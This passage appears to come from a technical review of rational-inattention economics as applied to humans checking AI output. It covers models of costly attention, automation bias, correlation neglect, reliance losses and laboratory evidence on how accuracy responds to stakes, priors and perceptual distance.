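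*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who searches an AI's draft for a defect and repairs it if they find it. The longer the worker looks, the less each further minute adds to the chance of finding it. In Lijo's example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it gets through. As long as the AI's error rate is above 0.85%, a worker who checks optimally lets through a defect in 0.85% of drafts, so a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate. Once the error rate falls below 0.85%, the worker stops checking.

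Lijo's rate stays constant because the worker delivers every draft, repaired or not. The overseer can only accept or reject changes. The rate of flaws among accepted changes stays at 3.5%, but the total number of accepted flaws rises because the overseer accepts more changes as the AI improves. Lijo's exact result also depends on assumptions about how the worker searches. If the worker stops at the first defect instead of reading to the end, slightly more defects get through as the AI improves.

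The models differ on how suddenly checking stops. With the Shannon cost, it tapers off as the flaw rate approaches 3.5%. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) find abrupt switches between doing the work by hand, giving it to an AI and verifying the result, and giving it to an AI and accepting the result unchecked. Two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to detect errors can therefore make different choices. The model assumes no bias or misplaced trust. Workers weigh success against their own effort, while the institution puts different values on both. For some workers, a better AI makes their work less valuable to the institution.

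### Predictions about what readers take in

On this view, readers absorb what could affect their decision. The overseer uses all 0.016 nats to decide which changes to accept and which to reject. An overseer might correctly approve a change and afterwards be unable to explain how it works, because the decision didn't depend on knowing that.

Trust reduces reading once the AI is reliable enough. At λ = 5 the overseer reads most when about 11% of changes have flaws, close to the 10% at which accepting and rejecting unread would be equally good. Below 11%, the overseer reads less with each improvement in the AI's record. Matějka and McKay prove that when an option's prospects improve, the reader takes it at least as often in every state. A better reputation for the AI therefore raises the chance that the overseer will accept a particular flawed change. Advice that arrives before the reader checks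 can have the same effect by moving the prior, as in Chen and colleagues' treatment example.

The errors lean towards the default, the option the reader would take without reading. In the solved case, the overseer accepts 63% of flawed changes and rejects only 7% of sound ones, although accepting a flawed change is by far the worse mistake. Matějka and McKay express this tendency as a bonus added to an option's payoff. The overseer behaves as if accepting carried a bonus of 11.7 over rejecting, which outweighs the loss of 9 from a flaw. If 15% of the AI's changes had flaws, the default would be to reject, and the overseer would reject 61% of the sound changes.

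The model also predicts that the overseer will catch different kinds of flaws at the same rate if they have the same consequences. Suppose the 5% of changes that are flawed consist of 2% that charge customers twice and 3% that lose payments, and each does the same harm. The overseer will then catch 37% of each kind, even if double charging shows up in a single line and finding a lost payment means tracing four functions. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call this property invariance under compression. They prove that only the Shannon cost has it among *posterior-separable costs*, a wider class in which the cost of reading is the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty, not necessarily entropy.

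Similarly, a reader who knows beforehand that two options always have the same payoff treats them as one. If an AI offers three wordings of the same repair, such a reader is no more likely to choose that repair than if the AI had offered it once. In the ordinary logit model, each extra copy would make the reader more likely to choose it.

These predictions don't all depend on the Shannon cost. Maćkowiak and colleagues observe that random mistakes occur in any model with noisy signals, and that in most models with costly information, people respond more accurately when stakes are higher. Inactive options and fixed posteriors require a reader who can choose freely what to learn, but not a cost based on entropy. The exact logit rule and the equal treatment of facts with equal consequences do require the Shannon cost. Equal treatment is the least plausible prediction for someone reading code,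 and laboratory data that Dean collected with Nathaniel Neligh fit better if some states are harder to tell apart than others. The link between reliability and accepting advice unread is more robust, since it also appears in the models of verification and search.

### What the model leaves out

The Shannon cost depends only on probabilities, so the order, wording and layout of a text don't affect it. A warning has the same Shannon cost for the overseer whether it appears in the first line or in a footnote on the ninth page. Two reports with the same content are equally good in this model, even if one is clear and the other is muddled. One could assign the muddled report a higher λ, but the model gives no way to calculate how much higher.

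In this view, the reader also understands the options perfectly and is uncertain only about the state. *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) questions this with the example of people choosing health insurance. Someone may choose a poor plan because they misjudged their future medical bills, or because they misread the deductible or never worked out which plan had the higher coverage. Better forecasts would help only with the first problem. Similarly, an overseer might judge a change correctly but not realise that accepting it sends it straight to customers.

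The most important assumption for oversight is that the reader's prior is correct. Suppose 10% of changes have flaws but the overseer believes 5% do. The overseer reads only as much as a 5% rate would justify and accepts 63% of flawed changes, so accepted flaws make up 6.3% of all changes, compared with 2.2% for an overseer who knows the true rate. An overseer who believes the rate is 3.4% reads nothing and accepts every flawed change.

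Lijo calculates how much time such a mistake wastes. In the example with the five-minute search, a worker who believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is can save about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall after dealing with the defects that escape. A worker who believes the AI is ten times less reliable than it is loses only 7 minutes. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI model, rather than a person, reviewed AI-written briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made errors ten times less often than it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true error rate.

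A reader can't easily correct an over-optimistic prior by continuing as before. Under Lijo's formula, a worker needs to check 352 drafts in a row without finding a defect to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. For the overseer's threshold of 3.5%, the number is 85 flawless changes in a row. An overseer who has stopped reading collects no such evidence and learns about flaws only when they cause trouble.

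The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) partly fit the model. People who worked with AI agents checked more when the stakes seemed high, and less when they were short of time or the AI had succeeded repeatedly. One participant began checking carefully again after an AI cited an article that did not exist, as a reader should after learning that their prior was too favourable. But some participants' accounts suggested that their checking had lapsed without their noticing at the time, whereas a reader who chooses how much to check would have known.

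## The view that readers do not allocate attention optimally

In the priced-attention model, readers always direct their attention where it is worth most given their prior beliefs, though they can still miss a flaw. Many psychologists and behavioural economists doubt that people do this. They think attention often goes to things that don't matter for the decision, and that people misuse advice even after they have taken it in.

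### Attention drawn by what stands out

According to research reviewed by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) in *Salience*, goals direct people's attention, as when someone searches a messy drawer for keys, but things can also attract attention automatically because they contrast with their surroundings, are surprising, or are prominent. Psychologists call such things *salient*. People find a red T among blue Ls very quickly, however many Ls there are. Adding a red object to a field of green ones makes people worse at looking for something else. Bordalo and colleagues class rational inattention as a theory of goal-driven attention, and argue that salient things sometimes draw attention away from people's goals even in important decisions.

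In their model, a person values an option by adding up its attributes, but gives too much weight to salient attributes and too little to the rest. An attribute becomes more salient as its value moves further from the average across the options, and less salient if its value rises by the same amount for every option.

Suppose an AI proposes two repairs for a fault, and the overseer must choose one. The first gains 4 units of payoff through speed and loses 10 through added risk, for a total of −6. The second gains 1 and loses 6, for a total of −5, so it is the better choice. Speed stands out because the first repair is four times as good on speed but less than twice as bad on risk. An overseer who gives speed one and a half times its proper weight will score the repairs at −4 and −4.5 and choose the first. If contrast depends on proportions, multiplying every payoff by ten won't correct this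 mistake.

True information can therefore do harm. Bordalo and colleagues describe a salesman who truthfully tells a customer that a phone can break, then sells them overpriced insurance. But salient things don't always capture attention. Experienced drivers are rarely distracted by a person who appears on the pavement, and people counting ball throws have failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. Much of the evidence comes from visual search and consumer choice, so it is hard to say how strong the effect would be for an engineer reading code.

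### Dropping small factors

Gabaix (2011), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, describes a milder departure from the optimum. People attend to what seems important, but they do so through a simplified picture of the problem that leaves most factors out. Let $\sigma_i$ be the typical size of factor $i$, $b_i$ the amount by which the best action changes per unit of that factor, and $\kappa$ the cost of attention. In the simplest case, the person responds to a fraction $m_i$ of the factor:

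$$m_i=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\kappa}{b_i^2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The person ignores any factor that would typically change the action by less than $\sqrt\kappa$.

This is close to rational inattention for the manager who estimates materials and shipping costs separately. With $\kappa=0.5$, the manager responds to 97% of a change in materials costs and 50% of a change in shipping costs. The manager who faced a price of 0.69 per bit has exactly the same average responses.

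The models differ when the manager needs only the total cost. A rationally inattentive manager takes a noisy reading of the total, so an extra dollar of shipping moves the estimate as much as an extra dollar of materials. Gabaix's manager thinks about the two costs separately and still gives shipping half its proper weight. If the AI's report printed the total, this difference would disappear. Framing therefore matters in Gabaix's model, as in his example of people who judge their real wage growth by their pay rise and neglect inflation.

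Gabaix also expects people to notice direct effects more readily than indirect ones. For example, employees would rather have a tax imposed on their employer than on themselves, although in theory wages adjust so that take-home pay is the same either way. An overseer might likewise check how a code change affects one function and neglect the other functions that depend on it.

### Automation bias

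*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias leads people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. The report finds evidence of it with AI, including in medical diagnosis, though the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

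Such errors are easy to overcount. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a common measure of them, how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing wrong AI output. But a sensible person will sometimes do this. Suppose a reader is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, the odds are three to one that the AI is right. The reader should therefore switch, even though this means abandoning a correct judgement in a quarter of disagreements.

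If the reader alone is right 98% of the time, the odds are more than five to one in the reader's favour, and switching to the AI's answer is a mistake. Easy tasks therefore give better evidence of bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) covers only wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. People at the US Military Academy had about 60% lower odds of following it than the general public, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice-round performance.

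The usual explanation of automation bias also involves limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes the bias to how people allocate attention and finds that they skip checks most when mentally overloaded. A rational reader with other demands on their attention would skip checks too. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

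### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83%. If the AI has read the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flags as independent will believe it is 83%, a mistake called *correlation neglect*.

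Their model treats evidence as a collection of cues, each equal to the true value of some quantity plus independent noise. The reader and the AI each average the cues they have. The *precision* of an estimate is one divided by its error variance, and it grows in proportion to the number of cues. Let $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precisions of the prior, the reader's evidence and the AI's answer, and let $\omega$ be the share of the AI's cues that the reader already has. A reader who neglects the overlap weights all three sources by their precision, and has an expected squared error of

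$$\frac1T+\frac{2\omega\tau_A}{T^2},\qquad T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$$

The first term is the error the reader expects to make. The second is the penalty for overlap. Without the AI, the error would be $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$. Comparing the two shows that the AI's answer makes the reader less accurate when

$$\tau_A<(2\omega-1)(\tau_0+\tau_H)$$

This can happen only if the reader already has more than half of the AI's cues.

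Suppose the reader has eight cues with a combined precision of 1, and the prior also has a precision of 1. The reader already has two thirds of the AI's cues.

| AI's cues (shared with reader) | Reader alone | Reader who neglects overlap | Best use of both answers | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 6 (4) | 0.50 | 0.496 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 12 (8) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

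The figures are expected squared errors. In the first row, the reader gains one new cue but counts two old ones twice, and so thinks the error has fallen to 0.42 when it has risen to 0.51. A reader who combined the answers correctly would gain from the AI in every row. In the last row, the AI has all of the reader's cues and four more, so the reader would do better to copy its answer. Amin and colleagues argue that if an AI improves by drawing more cues from the same pool, the overlap stays roughly constant, so the double counting would remain.

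The harm in the first row is small, and it depends on the reader giving the AI's answer full weight. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, test an extended model on data from people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with GPT-4o or a smaller Llama model. Participants gave the AI's information little more than a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule would. In the researchers' model, an AI trusted that little can make people less accurate only when they already have more than 86% of its evidence. Participants already had an estimated 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's.

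Kong and colleagues could also reject complete correlation neglect from their data, but the overlap was too small for them to tell how well people allow for it. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI help. Participants with GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone, so these participants would have gained from trusting the AI more.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

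Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two ways of using advice badly. A person's *reliance level* is how often they follow the AI when it disagrees with their own judgement. *Reliance loss* comes from following it too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate them, Guo and colleagues calculate the best payoff that anyone could get with the same reliance level, by following the AI in the cases where it has the greatest advantage:

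$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}$$

Here $R$ is the best possible payoff, $R_m$ the best payoff at the person's reliance level, $B$ the person's actual payoff, and $R_0$ the payoff from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better.

The overseer with a 5% flaw rate and λ = 5 illustrates both losses, if accepting a change counts as following the AI and rejecting it counts as using the overseer's own judgement. Perfect decisions would give a gross payoff of 0.95, and accepting everything would give 0.50, so the possible gain is 0.45. The overseer accepts 91.2% of changes and gets 0.60. Someone who accepted the same share but knew which changes were sound would get 0.912. The reliance loss is therefore about 8% of the possible gain, and the discrimination loss is about 70%.

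Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions. Participants followed the AI more often than they should have, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of the loss came from their failure to tell good advice from bad, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

However, the overseer in the example allocates attention optimally. This method compares readers with one who perceives everything on the page perfectly, so discrimination loss includes the loss from skipping information that a rational reader would choose not to read. A large discrimination loss is therefore not evidence of bias by itself.

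### How much costly attention can explain

Defenders of rational inattention can make the same point about other apparent biases. Gabaix's *Behavioral inattention* (2019) models many of them, including correlation neglect and base-rate neglect, as a person responding only partly to a fact and otherwise relying on a default. It measures attention on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Across studies of hidden parts of prices, such as taxes, average attention is 0.44, and it is higher when people have more reason to attend. This looks more like people economizing on attention than like a fixed defect. But the model fits any partial response, whatever its cause, so a good fit doesn't show that people chose the right amount of attention.

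Some defend attention to salient things as optimal because noticing what is sudden or unusual serves people well over a lifetime, even if it sometimes misleads them. Bordalo and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that this explains contrast, surprise and prominence together.

Correlation neglect is harder to defend as a rational use of limited attention. Finding out where an AI got its evidence takes effort, so a rational reader may not know how much of it overlaps with their own. But they should still allow for the average overlap rather than assume there is none.

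The defence also requires the overseer to have a correct prior about the AI. An overseer who is too optimistic can allocate attention optimally given that prior and still approve every flaw. Whether to call this a bias is partly a matter of definition, but the remedy is different. Such an overseer needs better information about the AI's record, and telling them to concentrate will not help.

Another objection, which goes back to Herbert Simon, is that choosing what to attend to itself takes thought and may be harder than the original decision. If a person must also choose how much thought to give to that choice, the series of choices never ends. In the accept-or-reject case, optimal reading raised the overseer's net payoff from 0.50 to 0.52. If the effort of working out how to read lowers that payoff by more than 0.02, the overseer does better to accept everything unread.

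Gabaix avoids this regress by assuming that people decide in advance which factors to notice, using a rough estimate of the loss from ignoring each one, and then apply the same policy to many decisions. People can also avoid it through practice. An engineer who has reviewed hundreds of changes may have learned good habits without calculating anything, but habits that suited one AI system may not suit the next.

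### A reader who distrusts the prior

A reader who knows that their prior might be wrong can allow for it. Hansen, Miao and Xing (2025), in *Robust inattentive discrete choice*, model a reader who has a best guess $\hat\mu$ about the probabilities and chooses a strategy that would still do fairly well if that guess were wrong:

$$\max_{P}\;\min_{\mu}\;\; E_\mu[u]-\lambda I_\mu+\xi\sum_x\mu(x)\log\frac{\mu(x)}{\hat\mu(x)}$$

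For each strategy $P$, the reader considers the prior $\mu$ under which $P$ does worst. The last term gives less weight to priors further from the best guess $\hat\mu$, and a small $\xi$ means the reader strongly doubts that guess. The solution is the weighted logit rule from the previous section, applied to a more pessimistic prior proportional to $\hat\mu(x)e^{-v(x)/\xi}$, where $v(x)$ is the reader's payoff in state $x$ after subtracting the cost of attention.

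Suppose the overseer believes that 3% of changes have flaws, and λ is 5. An overseer who has no doubts accepts every change unread. With doubt ($\xi=20$), the overseer reads as if the rate were about 4.5% and accepts 72% of flawed changes. Doubt can also lead a reader to consider more options. The engineer with five possible causes of a fault considered only the top two when λ was 1. With $\xi=1$, the engineer also considers the third, and picks it more than a fifth of the time when it is the true cause.

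Doubt of this kind protects an overseer from trusting an AI too much, but the extra reading isn't worth the effort if the AI is as good as the overseer believes. The doubt applies only to the prior, so it doesn't help a reader who overestimates their own ability to spot a flaw. Allowing for it also makes the calculation harder, which strengthens Simon's objection.

### Observations that would separate bias from economy

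Both views predict that people will miss flaws, so researchers can't tell which is right by counting mistakes. A better test is to change something that should make no difference, such as by highlighting a harmless line in some copies of an AI's report. An optimal reader who knew that the highlighting meant nothing would ignore it, whereas salience predicts that people would miss more flaws elsewhere. Moving a warning from the ninth page to the first is a weaker test, because it also saves the reader effort.

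Another test is to have people finish their own check before they see the AI's advice, so that wrong advice can't do harm by replacing the check. If they still give up well-founded judgements for advice they know to be less reliable, saving effort doesn't explain it. To test for correlation neglect, the same people could work with two equally accurate AIs, one of which relies mostly on evidence the people already have. Kong and colleagues point out that people who understand the overlap, unlike those who neglect it, will change the weight they give the AI when the overlap changes.

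Researchers could also tell people the AI's true error rate. If people then check its advice as much as that rate justifies, their earlier mistake was a wrong prior belief about the error rate. If they understand the rate but don't change how much they check, habit is a better explanation.

Raising the stakes gives less decisive evidence, because a failure to respond could reflect either a bias or a fixed capacity for attention. Results are also harder to interpret when readers are unsure of the prior. Hansen and colleagues show that such readers can fail the standard tests of optimal attention while still making the best use of what they know.

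## Laboratory tests of how attention responds to stakes and difficulty

Economists have tested these views mostly with simple pictures, where the experimenter knows the right answer and can change how much it pays. Dean and Neligh ran four such experiments with students at Columbia and New York University. In each round, a participant saw a screen of red and blue balls, usually 100 of them, and chose between options whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, and a very few participants counted the balls. Participants had to stay until everyone had finished, so rushing did not let them leave sooner. Most mistakes therefore happened because participants were unwilling to put more effort into a question they could have answered.

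### Inferring attention from choices

Experimenters cannot see what a participant has taken in, but they can give the same problem many times, rearranging the balls each time, and record how often the participant picks each option in each state. Economists call the result *state-dependent choice data*.

In one of Dean and Neligh's experiments, the screen held either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability, and 52 participants had to say which. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point was a 1% chance of winning $40. Dean and Neligh paid in chances because standard theory implies that people value twice the chance of a prize exactly twice as much, which need not hold for twice the money. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalysed the data and give the pooled choices, as shares of all rounds at each prize:

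| Prize | Answer | 49 red balls | 51 red balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | "49" | 37% | 20% |
| 5 points | "51" | 13% | 30% |
| 95 points | "49" | 39% | 14% |
| 95 points | "51" | 11% | 36% |

At 5 points, participants answered "49" in 57% of rounds and were right in 65% of those rounds (37 out of every 57). This 65% is the posterior that their choices reveal. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, prove that a person who chooses sensibly must have learned at least as much as their choices reveal. They may have learned more without using it. Similarly, a record of which AI-written changes an overseer accepted, and which of those later proved faulty, would show how much information the overseer used in those decisions, but not everything the overseer learned from reading the changes.

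### Two conditions for optimal attention

Caplin and Dean ask what such data must look like if a person allocates attention optimally, whatever attention costs that person. Their first condition, *no improving action switches*, says that people make the best use of what they have learned. Let $P_i(a,x)$ be the share of rounds of problem $i$ in which the state was $x$ and the person chose option $a$, and let $u_i$ be the payoffs. For every option $a$ that the person chose, and every alternative $b$,

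$$\sum_x P_i(a,x)\,u_i(a,x)\;\ge\;\sum_x P_i(a,x)\,u_i(b,x)$$

If replacing every choice of $a$ with $b$ would have paid more, the person was misusing their information.

The second condition, *no improving attention cycles*, compares several problems. Let $G_i(j)$ be the gross payoff in problem $i$ of someone who had the information that the person's choices revealed in problem $j$, and who made the best use of it. For any set of problems numbered 1 to $n$,

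$$G_1(1)+G_2(2)+\dots+G_n(n)\;\ge\;G_1(2)+G_2(3)+\dots+G_n(1)$$

Caplin and Dean's example has two equally likely states. In the first problem, a right answer is worth 10 in one state and 20 in the other, and the person is right two thirds of the time. In the second, a right answer is worth only 10 in either state, yet the person is right three quarters of the time. The expected gross payoffs are 10 and 7.5, for a total of 17.5. If the person had swapped the levels of attention given to the two problems, the total would have been higher, at 11.25 + 6.67 = 17.92.

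No cost of attention can explain this behaviour. Write $K(1)$ and $K(2)$ for the costs of the two ways of attending. If each was the best choice for its own problem, then

$$G_1(1)-K(1)\ge G_1(2)-K(2)\quad\text{and}\quad G_2(2)-K(2)\ge G_2(1)-K(1)$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves the condition above, which the example breaks. Caplin and Dean also prove the converse, that if a person's choices satisfy both conditions, they are optimal for some cost of attention.

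The result allows for hard limits on attention and for people who gather information step by step and stop when they have seen enough, so it covers a participant who counts balls one at a time. This generality also makes the two conditions easy to satisfy, and even a participant who answers "49" every time without looking at the screen meets both.

### Larger prizes and extra options

In the ball task, the first condition requires people to answer "49" at least as often when there are 49 red balls as when there are 51. The second requires that accuracy never fall as the prize rises. Dewan and Neligh (2020) point out in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention* that people would violate the second condition if high stakes made them too nervous to concentrate.

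Accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. In the 2018 draft of their paper, Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of either condition for 81% of participants. Another 17% violated only the second condition, and 2% violated only the first. Dean's *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (2022) gives the same figures, and the 2023 published version of the paper draws the same general conclusion.

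The 81% is weaker evidence than it may seem. Each participant answered 50 questions at each prize, so accuracy would have to drop by roughly 18 percentage points between two prizes before the drop could be clearly distinguished from chance. Dean and Neligh call this setting undemanding. The rise in average accuracy is better evidence that people responded to the prize, because it is too large to be explained by chance.

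Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments rules out more explanations. There were again 49 or 51 red balls, and 28 participants chose between a safe option worth 50 points and a second option worth slightly less than 50 with 49 red balls and slightly more with 51. Few checked how many balls were red. Dean and Neligh then added a gamble worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. When there were 51, participants now took the second option in 56% of rounds, up from 28%, although its payoff had not changed. The gamble gave them a reason to check, and sometimes they learned that the second option was best.

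In models where people's information stays the same whatever the options, adding an option can never make an existing one more popular. The gamble also doesn't seem to have merely made the second option look more attractive, because with 49 red balls the second option's share hardly changed (5% before and 7% after). The result matches the effect that Matějka and McKay predicted, and it supports the idea that an overseer with more powers might read more. But only seven people faced each version of the payoffs, and in one version the effect was slight.

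In their own experiments, Caplin and Dean also found that people redirect their attention. When the payoffs changed to make it more important to tell certain states apart, participants got better at doing so.

### The test of fixed capacity

A reader with a fixed capacity would not become more accurate when the prize rises, because there would be no spare capacity to use. Caplin, Martin and colleagues turn this into a general test. They suppose that a person has a fixed set of ways to learn and always picks the one that suits the problem best. Then nobody should be able to improve the person's gross payoff in one problem by borrowing the information they used in another:

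$$G_i(i)\ge G_i(j)\quad\text{for every pair of problems } i \text{ and } j$$

This is stricter than Caplin and Dean's second condition, which concerns only the total across problems. When the prize was 5 points, participants were right 67% of the time and earned an average of 3.35 points. They would have averaged 3.75 with the attention they gave when the prize was 95 points. If that closer attention had taken no extra effort, they should have used it for both prizes.

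Caplin and colleagues applied the test to five tasks from three earlier studies. One was the polygon task from *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018). Participants saw 24 shapes and said whether more of them had seven sides or nine. Two others came from Dewan and Neligh, whose participants judged how many dots were on a screen (38 to 42) or how large an angle was (35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees).

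| Task | Accuracy at the lowest prizes | Accuracy at the highest prizes | Fixed capacity rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 or 51 red balls | 67% | 75% | Yes |
| More seven-sided or nine-sided shapes | 63% | 68% | Yes |
| Number of dots | 48% | 71% | Yes |
| Number of correct equations | 83% | 84% | No |
| Size of an angle | 45% | 44% | No |

The same 81 people did both the dot and angle tasks for the same prizes, which makes the two tasks useful to compare. People can recount the dots to be surer of their number, but looking at an angle for longer doesn't help much without a protractor. Caplin and colleagues suggest that a fixed-capacity model may suit tasks in which people reach their limit with little effort and extra effort adds nothing. In the equation task, where participants had to say whether three or four of seven equations were correct, accuracy was already high at the lower of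 the two prizes, so there was less room for improvement.

These results count against a fixed limit per question but not against a fixed rate of processing, because participants had as long as they liked and could have taken in more at the same rate by looking for longer. The engineer with five minutes can't do that, and may be closer to the person judging angles.

### Accuracy rises less than a Shannon cost predicts

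People respond to stakes, then, but by much less than the priced-attention model with a Shannon cost predicts. With two equally likely states and a prize of $r$ for a right answer, the weighted logit rule reduces to

$$\frac{\text{chance of being right}}{\text{chance of being wrong}}=e^{r/\lambda}$$

A prize 19 times as large therefore raises the odds of being right to the 19th power. At 5 points the odds were about 2 to 1, so at 95 points they should have been more than 500,000 to 1.

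| Prize (points) | Observed accuracy | Accuracy predicted from the first row | Price per nat (λ) that fits the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 99.6% | 44 |
| 70 | 72% | over 99.99% | 74 |
| 95 | 75% | over 99.999% | 85 |

To fit the data, the attention cost λ would have to rise about twelvefold as the prize rose nineteenfold, but λ is supposed to be a characteristic of the person that stays the same whatever the prize.

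Average accuracy can rise too slowly with the prize even if each participant has a constant λ. For example, if two thirds of participants had a very high λ and always guessed, while the rest had a very low λ and always counted, average accuracy would be 67% at every prize. Dean and Neligh therefore repeated the analysis for each participant. In 221 comparisons between two prizes for the same participant, accuracy rose significantly too slowly in 66 and significantly too fast in only 8. Some screens may have been easier than others, which could also make one person's accuracy rise slowly, but Dean and Neligh doubt that screens of 100 scattered balls varied enough in difficulty.

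### When one state is more likely

A third experiment kept the prize at $10 and varied the prior. There were either 47 or 53 red balls, and Dean and Neligh told their 54 participants how likely each number was. If the more likely number stands for sound AI work and the other for flawed work, the experiment resembles a situation where an AI becomes more reliable and its overseer knows the true flaw rate.

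| Probability of the likelier state | Likelier state identified | Rarer state identified | Overall accuracy | Accuracy without looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 71% | 74% | 50% |
| 60% | 88% | 62% | 78% | 60% |
| 75% | 90% | 60% | 83% | 75% |
| 85% | 91% | 49% | 85% | 85% |

As the theory predicts, people missed the rarer state more often as it became rarer. They took the prior into account, unlike people with strong base-rate neglect. But when the likelier state had a probability of 85%, the average participant gained nothing by looking, because participants who gave the less likely answer were right only about half the time.

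The priced-attention model also predicts which participants should stop looking. In the model, posteriors stay fixed as the prior changes. Suppose that when two answers were equally likely, a participant who answered A was right 70% of the time. Once A has a prior of 75%, that participant should not look at all and should always answer A. Among participants who the model clearly predicted would stop, between 33% and 46% gave the likelier answer every time, depending on the prior. Among those it clearly predicted would continue, 3% to 14% did. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most participants who should have stopped still gave the other answer at least occasionally. An overseer of a very reliable AI might likewise keep checking its work after the checks had stopped being useful.

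### States that are hard to tell apart

The fourth experiment tests whether people are equally accurate in all states with the same payoffs, as the Shannon cost implies. The 23 participants won $10 for correctly saying whether more than 50 balls were red. In one version, the number of red balls ranged from 41 to 60. The correct answer and the prize are the same for 51 red balls as for 60, so under a Shannon cost people should do equally well on both.

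Participants did much better with 60. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each extra ball away from 50. Economists say that nearby states have a small *perceptual distance*. Few people will find this surprising, but mutual information does not take perceptual distance into account.

Difficulty also affects how people respond to stakes. In the polygon task, the difference between the numbers of seven-sided and nine-sided shapes was 1, 2, 3 or 6. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) report accuracy for each difference in the first version of the capacity paper. As the prize rose from 1 point to 32, accuracy rose from 72% to 80% when the difference was 6. When the difference was 1, accuracy was 58% at the smallest prize, reached 63% at intermediate prizes, and was 59% at the largest. The largest prize therefore helped people mainly with the easier cases.

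### Other costs of attention

Economists have proposed several other cost functions to fit these results. A simple one raises mutual information to a power. The power that best fits the prize experiment is about 4.2, which means that doubling the information multiplies its cost by about 19. This falls between the two views that Sims's work inspired, since a power of 1 makes each unit of information equally costly and a very large power amounts to a fixed capacity. When Dean fits the prize and perceptual-distance experiments together, in a model that also allows for distance, the power falls to about 2.

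Another approach, used by Dean and Neligh, keeps the cost posterior-separable but measures uncertainty with *generalised entropy*, a family of measures that includes Shannon's. With their estimates, the cost rises without limit as a person approaches certainty, so the model predicts that people will stop well short of certainty even for large prizes. It predicts accuracy of about 69% for a 5-point prize and 76% for a 95-point prize, close to what Dean and Neligh observed.

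Neither change explains why 51 balls are harder to judge than 60. For that, Dean and Neligh turn to a cost devised by Hébert and Woodford, who group the states into overlapping *neighbourhoods*:

$$K=\sum_i \kappa_i\,\mu(X_i)\times\big(\text{expected fall in entropy within } X_i\big)$$

Here $X_i$ is a neighbourhood, $\mu(X_i)$ is its prior probability, and $\kappa_i$ is the penalty per unit of information within it. Dean and Neligh use one neighbourhood that contains every state and a small one for each adjacent pair, such as 50 and 51. Telling 50 from 51 therefore incurs two penalties, one from the pair's own neighbourhood and one from the general neighbourhood. The strategy with the lowest total penalty lets accuracy rise gradually with distance from the threshold, as participants' accuracy did. Hébert and Woodford show that a penalty of this kind can arise when people gather information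 a little at a time.

Dean mentions a further option, *The Cost of Information*, by Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz. In their approach, repeating an independent test always costs as much as running it the first time. Mutual information does not have this property. For an overseer at even odds, a check that is right 90% of the time yields 0.53 bits, but a second, independent check of the same quality adds only 0.21 bits, although it may take just as much work. Their cost is

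$$K=\sum_{x,y}\beta_{xy}\sum_s P(s\mid x)\log\frac{P(s\mid x)}{P(s\mid y)}$$

where $\beta_{xy}$ can be larger for states that are harder to tell apart. This allows for perceptual distance but goes only part of the way on stakes. Fitted to 67% accuracy at 5 points, it would still predict about 98% at 95.

| Cost of attention | Fits the slow response to stakes? | Fits perceptual distance? |
|---|---|---|
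| Shannon | No | No |
| Shannon raised to a power | Yes | No |
| Generalised entropy | Yes | No |
| Neighbourhoods with Shannon entropy | No | Yes |
| Neighbourhoods with generalised entropy | Yes | Yes |
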